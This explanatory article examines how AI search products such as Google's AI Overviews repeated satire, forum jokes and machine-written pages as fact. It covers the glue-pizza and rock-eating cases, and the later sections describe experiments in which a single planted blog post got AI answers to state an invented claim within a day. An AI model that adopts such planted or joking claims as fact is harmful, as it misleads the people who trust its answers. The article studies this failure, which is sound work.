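# When AI search answers trust jokes and unreliable web pages

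## How a search-based AI answer is made and where judging sources comes in

In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above ordinary search results, advised people to put glue in pizza sauce so the cheese would stick. The advice came from a joke on a discussion forum, but the summary presented it as a cooking tip.

An AI Overview is a search-based answer, which a language model writes from web pages that a search engine has just found. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot also write such answers, but AI Overviews probably reach more people than any of them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) describes them as the first result that Google's 2.5 billion monthly users see. Retrieval means fetching documents, here mostly web pages, and giving their text to the model while it answers. Engineers call the combination of retrieval and writing retrieval-augmented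 generation, or RAG, and companies often call it "grounding".

### Why language models search at all

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Training on a very large body of text, most of it from public web pages, sets the model's parameters, the numbers that govern those predictions. Once training ends, the model can answer questions from its parameters alone, without being given any documents. Closed-book accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly in this way.

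Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, represent a model answering without retrieval as y = f_θ(x), where x is the question, θ the model's parameters and y the answer. With retrieval, a retriever first searches a store of documents for text z that fits the question, and the model then computes y = f_θ(x, z). Retrieval adds input without changing the parameters, and the second formula has no term for whether z is true or whether its writer meant it seriously.

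There are still strong reasons to add z. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described the weaknesses of closed-book answering in its remedies ruling in the antitrust case against Google. Training data stop at a cutoff date, so a model whose data end in October 2024 cannot answer a question about Taylor Swift's engagement in 2025, and retraining is expensive and takes weeks or months. Models reproduce common facts fairly well but rare ones badly. When the training data contain nothing on a question, a model may still generate a plausible but false statement, which the industry calls a hallucination. The court found that grounding reduces hallucinations and gives the model access to current information.

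Asai and colleagues mention two further advantages: a person can check the answer against the retrieved text, and an operator can change what the system draws on by adding or deleting documents, without retraining it. In its current instructions for developers, Google gives much the same reasons for grounding: accuracy, recent information, and citations that build users' trust.

This process depends on the fetched pages deserving the weight the answer gives them. A witness who described Microsoft's chatbot told the court that generative AI products treat search results as fact, so the quality of the results directly affects the quality of the answers. In a post published after the glue answer, Google wrote that AI Overviews generally do not invent things as other products built on language models might. It said they go wrong when the system misinterprets a query or a nuance of language, or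 when the web has little good information.

An answer is faithful if it accurately reports what its source states, even if the claim is false. For example, if a web page jokingly recommends glue, an answer that repeats the recommendation as advice can be faithful but wrong. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) treats invented references as a shrinking problem and focuses on one that persists as models grow. Even a system that cites flawlessly has to draw on pages that deserve to be believed. This requires source judgement, which means deciding how much weight to give a page's claim based on who published it, why, and in what tone.

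### What can be wrong with a page

Satire makes false statements as a joke or a criticism, and its writer expects readers to notice that they are false. The clues are usually an absurd premise and the place of publication, since most readers of a satirical newspaper know it is satire. Sarcasm is a single remark meant to convey something other than its literal meaning, often the opposite, and its writer relies on tone and the surrounding conversation to make that clear. Google drew a similar distinction in its post by discussing satirical content separately from "sarcastic or troll-y content" on forums.

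A hoax is a false story whose maker wants people to believe it, at least for a while, for amusement or to prove a point. Deliberate deception is also meant to be believed, but for gain, such as selling a product or damaging an opponent. Trolling, which means posting nonsense to provoke a reaction, is a hoax if the troll wants anyone to believe it and sarcasm if not. Deceivers remove the signs of insincerity that satirists leave in view, so a system that catches every satirical article may still repeat a competent fraud.

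The term "low-quality source" covers pages whose claims nobody has checked or stands behind, such as an anonymous post or a machine-written article. Such pages can be sincere and are often right. Google's post calls forums a great source of authentic, first-hand information. A stranger's comment can help someone repair a dishwasher, for example, so a search company hesitates to exclude forums.

### The steps from question to answer

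Products differ, and companies keep much of the detail to themselves, but the court's findings and the companies' own documentation agree on the outline.

In the search-based system Google offers developers, the model first determines whether a search would improve the answer. If so, it generates one or more search queries, which may not resemble what the person typed. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes a technique called "query fan-out," in which AI Mode, the company's more conversational search product, issues several related searches at once across subtopics and combines the results. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, AI Overviews also work this way.

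For AI Overviews, Google also decides whether to show a summary at all. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. No sources are involved at this stage, but the intent behind a question can already be lost, because someone asking something silly for fun types the same words as someone asking in earnest.

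A search engine then ranks pages for each query. At this point it can have more information about a source than the model will have later. According to *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018), the signals search engines use include a page's text and title, the wording of links to it, and the behaviour of earlier searchers. *Does the Citation Matter?* notes that Google ranks academic and government sites above commercial ones for health queries. Other systems use much less information. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) describes the standard RAG pipeline as ranking documents by semantic similarity alone (how close their meaning is to that of the query), regardless of where they come from.

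Faster retrieval can also lower quality. Google grounds its Gemini models with FastSearch, which, the court found, retrieves fewer documents than Google Search and returns lower-quality results than the fully ranked ones. That finding concerns the Gemini models and does not name AI Overviews. But overviews evidently also draw on pages beyond the top visible results. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in overviews were absent from the first page of ordinary results for the same search.

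Whatever factors the ranking takes into account, it outputs only an ordered list, which shows that a page came third but not why.

A high rank is also a poor guide when all the candidates are bad, because one of them still has to come first. Golebiewski and boyd use the term "data void" for searches on which the relevant material is scarce, absent or "deeply problematic". One of their examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google each reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page held mostly material that weather, directory and property services generate automatically for every town in the country. With so little competition, a new site could reach the first page with modest effort.

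Manipulators have exploited data voids. After the shooting at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, they used Twitter and Reddit to tie the town's name, and then the gunman's, to the term "Antifa", and within hours they had influenced the first page of search results. A void can also fill with jokes without anyone meaning harm, if only humorists have written about a question. Google's post described a query about eating rocks as this kind of data void, and in 2025 Google reported improvements meant to keep overviews from appearing on such searches. Query fan-out may make voids more likely, because narrower searches have fewer pages to draw on.

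Next, many systems cut passages out of the pages they have found. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, built a pipeline to resemble those in common use. They extracted the raw text of pages from Google's results, without any visual features, and did not explicitly include the address, publication date or page headings. They then moved a window of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) over the text in steps of 256, scored each window by how well its numerical representation matched the question's, and kept only the highest-scoring one. The resulting passages averaged 365 words.

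This process removes the layout that identifies a forum thread as a forum. It may also remove the votes, as well as replies that laugh at a comment or correct it, if those replies fall outside the window. A satirical article loses its masthead and the absurd headlines beside it. The scoring also favors text that matches the question, so a deadpan sentence that answers the question directly can outrank the later paragraph where the joke becomes obvious.

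Developers can restore some of this information. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) tested an index in which each paragraph of a research paper began with the paper's title. This greatly improved retrieval of the right evidence, although the model that wrote the answers received no extra information about the source. A paragraph on its own often lacks the words needed to tell which document it belongs to. *MTRACE* (2025), a question-answering system for multilingual texts from different periods, groups passages from the same article and restores the article's title and identifier before the model receives them. Titles help identify a source and sometimes date it, but they do not restore votes, replies or the look of a site.

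The selected text now enters the model's context, the text from which it generates its answer. In the most common arrangement, as Asai and colleagues explain, the system joins the retrieved text to the question. Current commercial products keep more information about the source than Wan and colleagues' pipeline did. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, each search result includes the page's address, title, date of last update, and encrypted content. In newer versions, the model can also write and run code that filters the results before they reach the context. The stated criterion is relevance to the request.

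A web page's address is of some help in judging the source. If a model's training text often mentioned a certain satirical newspaper, including the newspaper's domain name in the context may well change the answer. But an address identifies only the site where the text now appears, and other sites can republish jokes. A geological software company, for example, had republished the satire behind Google's rocks answer on its own website. A forum's address is even less useful, because the same domain hosts both careful and silly comments.

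In the last step, the model writes the answer and the product attaches links. In Google's developer version, each link is tied to a marked passage of the answer and includes an address and a site name. Anthropic's citations also include up to 150 characters of the cited page, about one long sentence. The sources' tone mostly disappears at this stage because the model combines pages by different writers into one paragraph with an even, informative voice. A forum comment can appear beside a claim from a government site with nothing in the wording to distinguish them. In its 2025 document, Google acknowledges that both AI Overviews and AI Mode may misinterpret web content or miss context.

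### What readers did with a list of links

With a page of ranked links, the search engine chose which pages to show, and users decided what to read and whom to trust, as Xu and colleagues describe it. Someone looking for a way to keep cheese on a pizza would have seen a link with the forum's name, opened it, and read the joke among other posts, with its votes and replies.

Those readers were not especially rigorous. For *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*, 2,684 people assessed two live websites on a similar topic and commented on the credibility of each. They mentioned the look of the design in 46.1% of the comments, more often than anything else. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* also cites older research showing that people have always judged web sources unevenly. The search engine's ranking had also largely determined which sources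 readers saw. Golebiewski and boyd reported that Bing users went on to a further page of results for fewer than 3% of queries. Still, the look of a site helps to tell a forum from an encyclopaedia, and readers who judged badly mostly misled only themselves, whereas a search-based system that judges badly can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks.

With such a system, the judgement has to happen earlier, in the ranking, in the choice of passages or in the model, unless readers follow the links and judge the sources again themselves, which probably few do. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on organic (unpaid) results by 38% and increased searches that ended without a click by 33%. Those figures are only indirect evidence of how often readers check sources, because they do not show how often people open the pages that an overview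 cites. Xu and colleagues suspect that many people who read an overview do not realise that a machine wrote it.

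## Documented cases of jokes and poor pages repeated as fact

Most of the public evidence of this failure began as screenshots. Someone posted an absurd search answer, and then a journalist or the writer of the original joke traced it to its source page. The best-known cases date from May 2024, when Google had just opened AI Overviews to everyone in the United States.

### Glue in the sauce

The search "cheese not sticking to pizza" produced the glue answer. Gruber (2024), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, recorded the result on 23 May. The overview first gave the plausible-sounding advice to mix cheese into the sauce, to moisten the cheese and dry out the sauce. It then recommended adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" for more tackiness, a line quoted in 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users*.

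404 Media traced the tip to a user called Fucksmith on the discussion site Reddit, who had posted it 11 years earlier. The Journal (2024), an Irish news site, quoted a slightly different wording that names Elmer's, an American brand of glue. The post is deadpan, with a kitchen measure and a safety precaution, so little shows readers that it is a joke except the user's name and the fact that nobody cooks with glue. The overview kept the measure and the precaution but left out the user's name.

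404 Media connected the answer to the $60 million a year that Google pays Reddit for access to its content, and described Google's AI as "poisoned" by what people post there. That could mean the model learned the tip in training. But Google said that overviews draw on its ordinary ranking systems and show only information that top web results support, which would mean the model got the comment from a page retrieved for the search. Google did not list the pages behind this answer, so this second explanation relies on its general description of the product.

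### A rock a day

The advice to eat rocks is much easier to trace, because the page is still online and its owner has explained how the article got there. ResFrac's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021) reproduces the text of an article from The Onion, an American satirical newspaper. In it, geologists at UC Berkeley complain that the American diet lacks sediment. A Dr. Joseph Granger recommends eating pebbles, geodes or gravel with a meal and suggests hiding loose rocks in peanut butter or ice cream. The article also describes a five-pound cobblestone as "medium-sized" and ends with several overzealous Americans in hospital after trying to eat boulders.

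ResFrac, a geological software firm, posted The Onion's piece because the geophysicist pictured in it is one of the firm's advisers. Its customers presumably got the joke, but to anyone else, a company that works on geology looks like a natural source of advice from geologists.

Gruber recorded the overview's answer to "how many rocks should i eat". It attributed the advice to UC Berkeley geologists and cited the minerals and vitamins in rocks. It then presented the joke as one side of a disagreement among experts, adding that some people advise against eating pebbles regularly because they can get stuck in the large intestine. The version in The Journal cited ResFrac by name and included the tip about ice cream and peanut butter. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* describes a first-hand search that confirmed overviews were suggesting one to three rocks per day. None of the versions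 quoted or described in these sources included the boulders.

The article's rock advice also appeared in Google's featured snippets, as the journalist Tom Warren pointed out in a post that the Journal reproduced. Featured snippets are an older feature that copies a passage from a single page into a box above the results, without using a generative model. Google's search had therefore chosen a bad page even when it was only quoting. Because a snippet keeps the original sentences intact, though, readers have a fair chance of noticing the joking tone.

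The A.V. Club's *Google’s AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion* reported that a search for the colour of highlighter the CIA uses returned "black", the punchline of another Onion story, from 2005.

### Google's explanation and the objection to it

In Google's first response, spokesperson Meghann Farnsworth attributed the mistakes to "generally very uncommon queries" that did not represent most people's experience. Ryan Meade, the company's Irish policy manager, similarly told politicians in Dublin that most of the cases were searches for uncommon information with few results. Google gave a fuller account in the post it published after the glue answer.

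Google gave several reasons for the errors. The main reason for the answer about eating rocks was a data void. Google wrote that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and that the overview had "faithfully linked to one of the only websites that tackled the question". In other cases, Google said, the system had misread language on a page. Google also noticed nonsensical new searches that seemed designed to produce errors.

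Google said that people had also shared a very large number of faked screenshots, and that the alleged overviews about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression had never appeared. These were more dangerous than the pizza advice, and readers in May 2024 had no easy way to tell them from real overviews. A Google spokesperson had already told CNBC that some examples were doctored and that the company could not reproduce others.

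Platformer accepted part of this defence, agreeing that a question about making spaghetti with gasoline, another of that week's embarrassments, was quite uncommon. But it argued that asking how to get cheese to stick to pizza was a straightforward use of Google, and that the older search engine had handled such questions fine.

The objection is a good one, because the pizza search describes a real problem for home cooks and contains no trick or mention of glue. In its post, Google attributed the glue answer to forum content, not a data void. A data void therefore explains the answer about rocks reasonably well, but it hardly explains the glue answer, which repeated a joke in response to an ordinary question.

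Even if the queries were rare, as Farnsworth said, the failures could still have affected many people. Google handles billions of searches a day, and a particular wording can be rare even when many people want the same information.

Google found a violation of its content policies on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. Violations include content that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against the rules, and a false statement about roundabouts or highlighters would hardly qualify. Google also reported that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets in its own tests, but it published no accuracy figures for either. Featured snippets had also repeated the rock joke.

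Platformer called the forged screenshots "beside the point", because almost any screenshot seemed believable once Google really had recommended eating rocks. That is a fair comment on Google's reputation, but it is less helpful for working out what the system does, because a forged answer about depression would suggest a much more dangerous failure than the real cases show.

According to The Journal, Google was manually disabling overviews for each search known to go wrong. In its post, Google said that it does not simply fix queries one by one, and described broader changes, including limits on satire and user-written content.

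### The glue comes back

In June 2024 Colin McMillen, a former Google employee, searched for "how much glue to add to pizza" and got an overview that again recommended glue. Android Authority's *Google's AI eats its own words, recommends adding glue to pizza again* (2024) reported that the answer drew on news articles about the original mistake; the Reddit joke was not the cited source this time. One of those articles was from Business Insider, according to Roytburg's *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (2024). Katie Notopoulos, a Business Insider writer, had made and eaten a glue pizza.

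9to5Google reported that Google had already stopped showing overviews for the searches that triggered the original advice, and that McMillen's wording was new. The Verge got the same result as McMillen, along with a featured snippet that used the information. By the time 9to5Google tried, no overview appeared. Android Authority got no overview either, but it got a featured snippet suggesting "an eighth of a cup", taken from a recent news article. Reporters at Fortune, where Roytburg works, tried various searches on pizza, cheese and glue and got no overview.

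McMillen's question was far more leading than the first one because it presupposed that glue belongs on pizza and was only about how much to add. Android Authority called it "admittedly nonsensical", and Google could fairly have said that people do not ask this seriously.

Even so, the second error is in some ways more interesting than the first, because there was little wrong with its source. Business Insider had accurately reported that a machine recommended an eighth of a cup of glue and that this was ridiculous. The second answer misrepresented the article by repeating the recommendation as advice, whereas the first overview had repeated the Reddit comment faithfully. Ranking Business Insider above Reddit would not have prevented this mistake. The system needed to track who had made the recommendation and whether the writer agreed with it.

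Roytburg compared the result to a feedback loop, in which each article about the error gives the search engine more text containing the error. Google's spokesperson told her the company was still refining when and how it showed overviews.

### Jokes with labels on them

In several later cases, the original page was labelled as a joke, so these cases test whether the glue and rock errors occurred because the pages carried too few signs of one. The glue suggestion came from a Reddit comment, which has no masthead, and the rock satire had been reposted on a corporate site.

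Ben Black runs Cwmbran Life, a news site for a town in South Wales, and used to publish an invented story every April Fools' Day. In 2020 he wrote that Guinness World Records had recognised Cwmbran for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. He made up the number and a quotation from a resident. According to the BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news*, he marked the story as a prank the same afternoon, but a larger national news site published it the next day without his permission. He tried to have that copy removed, but it is still online.

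On 1 April 2025 Black searched for his old stories and found an AI Overview stating that Cwmbran reportedly had the world's highest concentration of roundabouts. A learner-driver website had also published the claim, and its article appeared beneath the overview. Google told the BBC it was looking into the matter.

The overview's "reportedly" is not a useful hedge, because the only report was a joke and its copies. It is also hard to know which page the system relied on. If it used Black's article, either the model received the label or the extraction step removed it, but a copy may have had no label at all. Sources disagree about when the label was added. According to Silicon UK's *Google AI Presents April Fool’s Joke As True*, Black updated the article after he found the overview, but the BBC, which interviewed him, dates the change to 2020. These uncertainties make the Cwmbran case weaker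 evidence about labels than it first appears.

The Encyclopedia of Arkansas posts a joke entry every April Fools' Day, keeps the old ones in a special section, and labels each as a joke in a subheading. The encyclopedia's *How Much Can You Trust AI?* recounts how a staff member searched Google for the history of caber toss in Arkansas and received an overview that drew uncritically on the joke entry. A few human readers also fall for these entries each year. Because the publisher's own page carried the label, copying by other sites cannot fully explain the error.

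In the Cape Breton case, the satire came from The Beaverton, a Canadian parody newspaper. In July 2024, Janel Comeau, a comedian and writer from Halifax, wrote an article for it about a new time zone for Cape Breton Island. The headline, *Cape Breton to create new, more annoying time zone*, makes the joke obvious. The first sentence calls the zone "small and incredibly annoying", and the mayor makes her announcement from a pizza restaurant.

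The following June, Daily Hive reported that Google's and Meta's AI had both cited Comeau's article in response to the search "does Cape Breton have its own time zone". By Comeau's account, both answers put the island's time 12 minutes ahead of mainland Nova Scotia's, as if the change had already happened, although her article had only said it would come "as early as next year". CBC News' *A satirical article said Cape Breton has its own time zone* (2025) covered the story two days after she described it online.

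This is a data void like the one in the rocks case, since serious writers have little reason to deny that an island has its own time zone. But a visitor planning a trip might reasonably ask whether it does. Olson (2025), in *Cape Breton Island "time zone"*, forwarded Comeau's remark to a mailing list for people who maintain the time-zone data that computers use, and warned them to be alert on 1 April 2026. He was evidently half joking, though a false entry in that data would affect many clocks.

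A neuroscience writer known as Neuroskeptic invented "Kyloren syndrome", named after a Star Wars villain, for a hoax paper meant to expose flaws in scientific publishing. Seven years later, according to The Decoder, Google's AI described it as a real condition that mothers pass to their children through mutations in mitochondrial DNA. Yet an ordinary Google search returned a PDF that clearly showed the paper was fake.

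### Satire from a trusted broadcaster

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) adds examples in which the misleading page came from a respected news organisation rather than a forum, a company, a parody site or a local publisher making a joke. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on the study. Journalists from 22 organisations judged the answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions.

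On 4 June 2025, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini's answer relied on "Charline Explodes the Facts", a satirical radio segment. It repeated the segment's lewd joke about Musk's right arm as fact and altered a quotation. The answer linked to a video from The Telegraph, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information, so a user who followed the link would not have discovered that the source was a comedy programme.

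When Radio France asked Perplexity why people hate Tesla, it based part of an otherwise factual answer on a satirical column. The answer included the claim that arriving in a Tesla at a left-wing family dinner can now provoke hostility and shame. Few readers would question this, because it resembles something a sociologist might say. It is much harder to recognize as a joke than the rock advice, which sounds ridiculous even without The Onion's name.

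Both prompts asked the assistants to use Radio France's material where possible, so these examples are less natural than a casual search. The instruction probably steered the assistants towards anything the broadcaster had published on the subject, including comedy. The result is still an error, because someone who asks for Radio France's reporting does not want its comedy. It also shows that the publisher alone is not enough to judge whether a page is reliable, because newspapers and broadcasters put satire and news on the same sites.

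The most recent satire-like case involves the SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction project whose horror stories take the form of files on dangerous objects. In June 2026 Futurism found at least 20 AI Overviews that presented SCP Foundation entries as fact. One was written in the first person as SCP-426, a cursed toaster "safely secured in a windowless containment chamber". The Next Web's *Google’s AI is confidently telling people that horror fan-fiction monsters are real* (2026) noted that the overviews mostly failed to mention that the entries were fictional.

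Most people who search for a catalogue number like that probably know the project already, so the harm may be slight compared with giving a cook bad advice. But a child who has just heard a frightening story at school gets the same answer as a fan. According to WinBuzzer's *Google AI Overviews State Some Fiction-Content as Facts* (2026), later checks could not reproduce one of the overviews, for SCP-565, and Google's AI Mode labelled that entry as fiction.

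### An update that never happened

In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), the search specialist Lily Ray describes a false claim that, unlike a joke, does not seem to have come from anyone who knew the truth. In 2025, she asked Perplexity for the latest news about search engine optimisation (SEO), the business of getting websites to rank higher. The answer included a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" that supposedly emphasised "deeper expertise" and "completion of the user journey". A core update is a broad change to the way Google ranks pages.

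Ray knew at once that Perplexity's answer was wrong. Google had not named its core updates in years, it already had a search feature called Perspectives, and a real update would have filled her inbox. Perplexity cited two machine-written posts on SEO agencies' blogs. Nothing marked the posts as jokes, and they used the vocabulary of a real announcement. Ray describes the warning signs on similar sites: generated images throughout, chatbots for customer support, and articles that promise to list an update's "winners and losers" but name no websites. Someone outside the SEO industry would struggle to use any of these signs, and most of them are lost when a system extracts the text.

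Ray posted about the error, and the only response she reports is that Perplexity's chief executive tagged his head of search in the replies. She writes that in 2026 ChatGPT, AI Mode and AI Overviews would still describe the false update's effects, although one model's answers to her further questions suggested that the update had not happened.

Her working theory is a loop in which a made-up detail appears in one machine-written article, automated sites copy it, and a search-based system then treats the copies as independent confirmation. This fits the way the story spread across several websites, but her own later test suggests that repetition is not always necessary.

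In January 2026 she wrote on her personal blog about a Google core update she had made up, adding that Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours AI Overviews confirmed the update, although hers was the only site to claim it. When asked about the pizza, AI Overviews linked her invention to Google's real trouble with pizza searches in 2024. ChatGPT also repeated the story but added that it did not match Google's formal communications.

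Ray wondered whether her site's good standing had helped. A BBC journalist then tried the same thing on a personal site with very little search traffic. His article ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Google's Gemini app, AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated the claim within a day, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Google again attributed the problem to data voids and said it was working to keep overviews from appearing in such cases. Ray objected that the product had been live for two years and that hundreds of millions of people were using it in the meantime.

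London Freelance Branch's *Do not fall for ‘AI summaries’* reports that a single Reddit post on an obscure subject can also be enough to get a false claim repeated as fact, even if the post ends with "Just kidding".

### What a case report can establish

The planted stories are the strongest evidence. When a claim exists on only one page and an answer repeats it the next day, the claim must have come from that page. The evidence for the rock answer is nearly as strong. The answer cited ResFrac and shared the article's odd details, several people obtained it independently, and Google admitted it. The Kyloren syndrome case is less certain, because The Decoder could say only that the fake paper was allegedly the source. Together, these cases show that products from at least four companies have confidently repeated claims from jokes or worthless web pages.

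The documented cases are little guide to how often AI search repeats jokes and poor pages as fact. People share funny answers, and the funniest are those that nobody is likely to believe. A wrong answer about a boiler part or a train connection is less likely to be shared. Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, treats the online amusement at such funny answers as a social phenomenon worth studying in itself. Willison (2024), in *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search*, had heard that providers of language models talk internally about "screenshot attacks", meaning bugs whose biggest risk is an embarrassing screenshot.

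These errors came to light because someone recognised them. Black, Comeau, Neuroskeptic and the Encyclopedia of Arkansas recognised their own jokes, and Ray recognised a false claim about her own profession. A less knowledgeable reader would have had no reason to save any of those answers, except perhaps the one about the 12-minute time zone. The known cases may therefore be a small part of the total, though it is impossible to say how small.

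Errors may also be overcounted. Some screenshots were forged, some people searched specifically to provoke an error, and reporters naturally keep searching until they find an example. Futurism found its 20 overviews by looking for more errors of the same kind, without counting the SCP entries that Google handled correctly.

Failure to reproduce a reported answer is also weak evidence that the report was forged. Google may have turned off overviews for that search before a second person tried it, as it apparently did with McMillen's, or it may have changed the system. The wording can also vary between users, as the different versions of the rock advice suggest. To measure how often search-based answers repeat such pages, someone has to choose the questions before seeing the answers and count the correct answers as well as the wrong ones.

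## Why an answer can match its source and still be false

Even when right and wrong answers are counted fairly, a single error rate can hide this failure because it averages over searches with very different risks. A search for a country's capital returns many pages that give the same correct answer, whereas a search for how many rocks to eat returned a joke.

### An error rate for search-based answers

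Suppose an answer rests on one main claim, and the retrieved evidence for that claim is either reliable or unreliable. Five quantities then determine how often the answer is false:

- u is the chance that the retrieved evidence is unreliable.
- a is the adoption rate, or how often the model repeats an unreliable page's claim as fact.
- f is the chance that an unreliable page's claim is false.
- e is the error rate when the evidence is reliable.
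- n is the error rate when the model sets the bad page aside and relies on its training or other pages, or abstains.

Together they give

P(false) = u·a·f + u(1 − a)·n + (1 − u)·e

The term u·a·f covers answers that are faithful to their source but false. Of the other two terms, one covers mistakes the model makes after rejecting a bad page, and the other covers ordinary errors, such as misreading a good page.

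The values below are illustrative guesses, not measurements. Let a = 0.9, f = 0.8, e = 0.05 and n = 0.1. Unreliable evidence then leads to a false answer 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 5% for reliable evidence. If 2% of common queries retrieve unreliable evidence, the error rate for common queries is 0.02 × 0.73 + 0.98 × 0.05, or about 6.4%. In data voids, where the share of queries that retrieve unreliable evidence (u) might be 60%, the error rate is 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 45.8%.

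If data voids make up 1% of searches, the overall error rate is about 6.8%, barely above the 6.4% for common queries. In a random sample of 1,000 searches, the voids would add about four false answers to an expected 64, but chance alone would typically move the total by about eight in either direction. Someone checking 1,000 random answers could easily miss that nearly half the answers to data-void searches are false.

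The average is also a poor guide to what needs fixing, as two possible improvements show:

| Change | Common queries | Data voids | All searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 45.8% | 6.8% |
| Adoption rate falls from 0.9 to 0.45 | 5.7% | 26.9% | 5.9% |
| Error rate on reliable evidence falls from 5% to 4% | 5.4% | 45.4% | 5.8% |

A company that tracked only the overall rate would slightly prefer the improvement where evidence is reliable, even though it would leave answers in data voids almost as bad as before.

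However, raising the adoption rate a increases errors only when the page is more likely to be wrong than what the model would otherwise say, because the error rate changes in proportion to f − n. If forum comments about dishwasher repairs are wrong 10% of the time and the model alone is wrong 30% of the time, the model should use the comments.

The formula also assumes that a model is equally likely to adopt true and false claims from unreliable pages. If the model rejects absurd claims more often, the a in u·a·f should be the adoption rate for false claims alone.

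### The cost of always following the document

Developers had good reasons to want models to follow retrieved text closely. *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) gives the example of a model trained on data from before Argentina's third World Cup win. Even when a document lists the wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, the model may still answer that Argentina has won twice. The paper proposes context-aware decoding, which pushes the model's word predictions further towards the document and away from what it would have written without one.

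*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) tests what happens when the document is wrong. Its benchmark, GRACE, keeps a question fixed and changes only the facts supplied with it, which come from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. In 267 cases, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered correctly without a document and was then given a wrong one. It then answered wrongly 19.9% of the time with ordinary prompting, 47.9% with context-aware decoding, and 69.7% with AdaCAD, a variant that gives the document more influence the more it changes the model's predictions. However, AdaCAD scored highest of all the methods when the supplied facts were right.

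Pham Van and Tran explain this trade-off with a formula much like the one above. A system scores 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If π is the share of documents that are right, any fixed rule for using them has an average score of

S(π) = π·S(1) + (1 − π)·S(0)

This is a straight line between the rule's score when every document is right, S(1), and its score when every document is wrong, S(0). Someone who knew π could choose the best rule for each value, and their scores would form a convex curve that never falls below any single rule's line. A rule that is best when documents are mostly right can therefore score far below another rule when they are mostly wrong.

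Their tests of existing methods fitted this pattern. With the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B model, methods that followed the document or let the model choose scored between 64 and 72 points out of 100 when the document was right, and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong. This suggests that no single level of trust in a search product can suit both common queries and data voids. The theory assumes that deployments differ only in how often documents are right, but data voids probably differ in other ways too, such as how obscure the subject is.

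A page may conflict strongly with the model's own answer because the page is false or because the model is out of date, so measuring the conflict does not show which one is wrong. When Pham Van and Tran gave Llama wrong documents, AdaCAD's measure of disagreement averaged 0.375 if the model's own answer was right and 0.367 if it was wrong.

### How much a page should change a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence, shows what a judgement about a source has to supply. In the rule's simplest form, the odds that a claim is true after seeing a page equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the chance of finding such a page if the claim is true, divided by the chance of finding it if the claim is false.

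Suppose a claim starts with a 1% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99. Finding a page that is 50 times more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false raises the odds to 50 to 99. The claim's probability is now about 34%, so it is still more likely to be false than true.

If a joke is equally likely to appear whether the claim is true or false, its likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 1%. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) state the general principle in *From Evidence to Belief* that irrelevant evidence should leave a probability unchanged. Satire may count slightly against a claim, because The Onion's article would not be funny if geologists really recommended eating rocks. If the ratio were one-fifth, the probability would fall to about 0.2%.

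The same sentence can therefore justify a belief of 34% or 1%, depending on who wrote it and why. Sometimes a reader cannot tell whether a page is sincere or a joke. Suppose a sincere page making the claim appears 50% of the time if the claim is true and 1% of the time if it is false, while a joke making the same claim appears 10% of the time either way. If the two look identical and never appear together, the reader will see such a page 60% of the time if the claim is true and 11% of the time if it is false. That is a ratio of about 5.5, which raises the probability that the claim is true to only about 5%. A masthead or a silly username would help the reader decide which kind of page it is, but text extraction often removes such clues.

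Copied pages can also make a claim look better supported than it is. If three pages independently support the claim and each has a ratio of 50, the ratios multiply to 125,000, and the probability rises from 1% to about 99.9%. But if two of the pages copied the first, and would have done so whether or not the claim was true, they add no evidence, and the probability should stay at 34%, or at 1% if all three pages are copies of a recognised joke.

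Two sites repeated Ben Black's roundabout story, which included a number he had invented. A system that treated all three as independent, sincere reports would rate that number as almost certainly correct. Lily Ray's theory about the false Google update involves the same mistake. But repetition can add evidence, as when a newspaper checks a story before reprinting it.

Counting copies as independent sources can also overwhelm a sensible prior belief. If a claim has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being true, one page with a likelihood ratio of 50 raises that chance to about 0.05%, still far too low to repeat the claim as fact. Three such pages, wrongly counted as independent, raise it to 56%.

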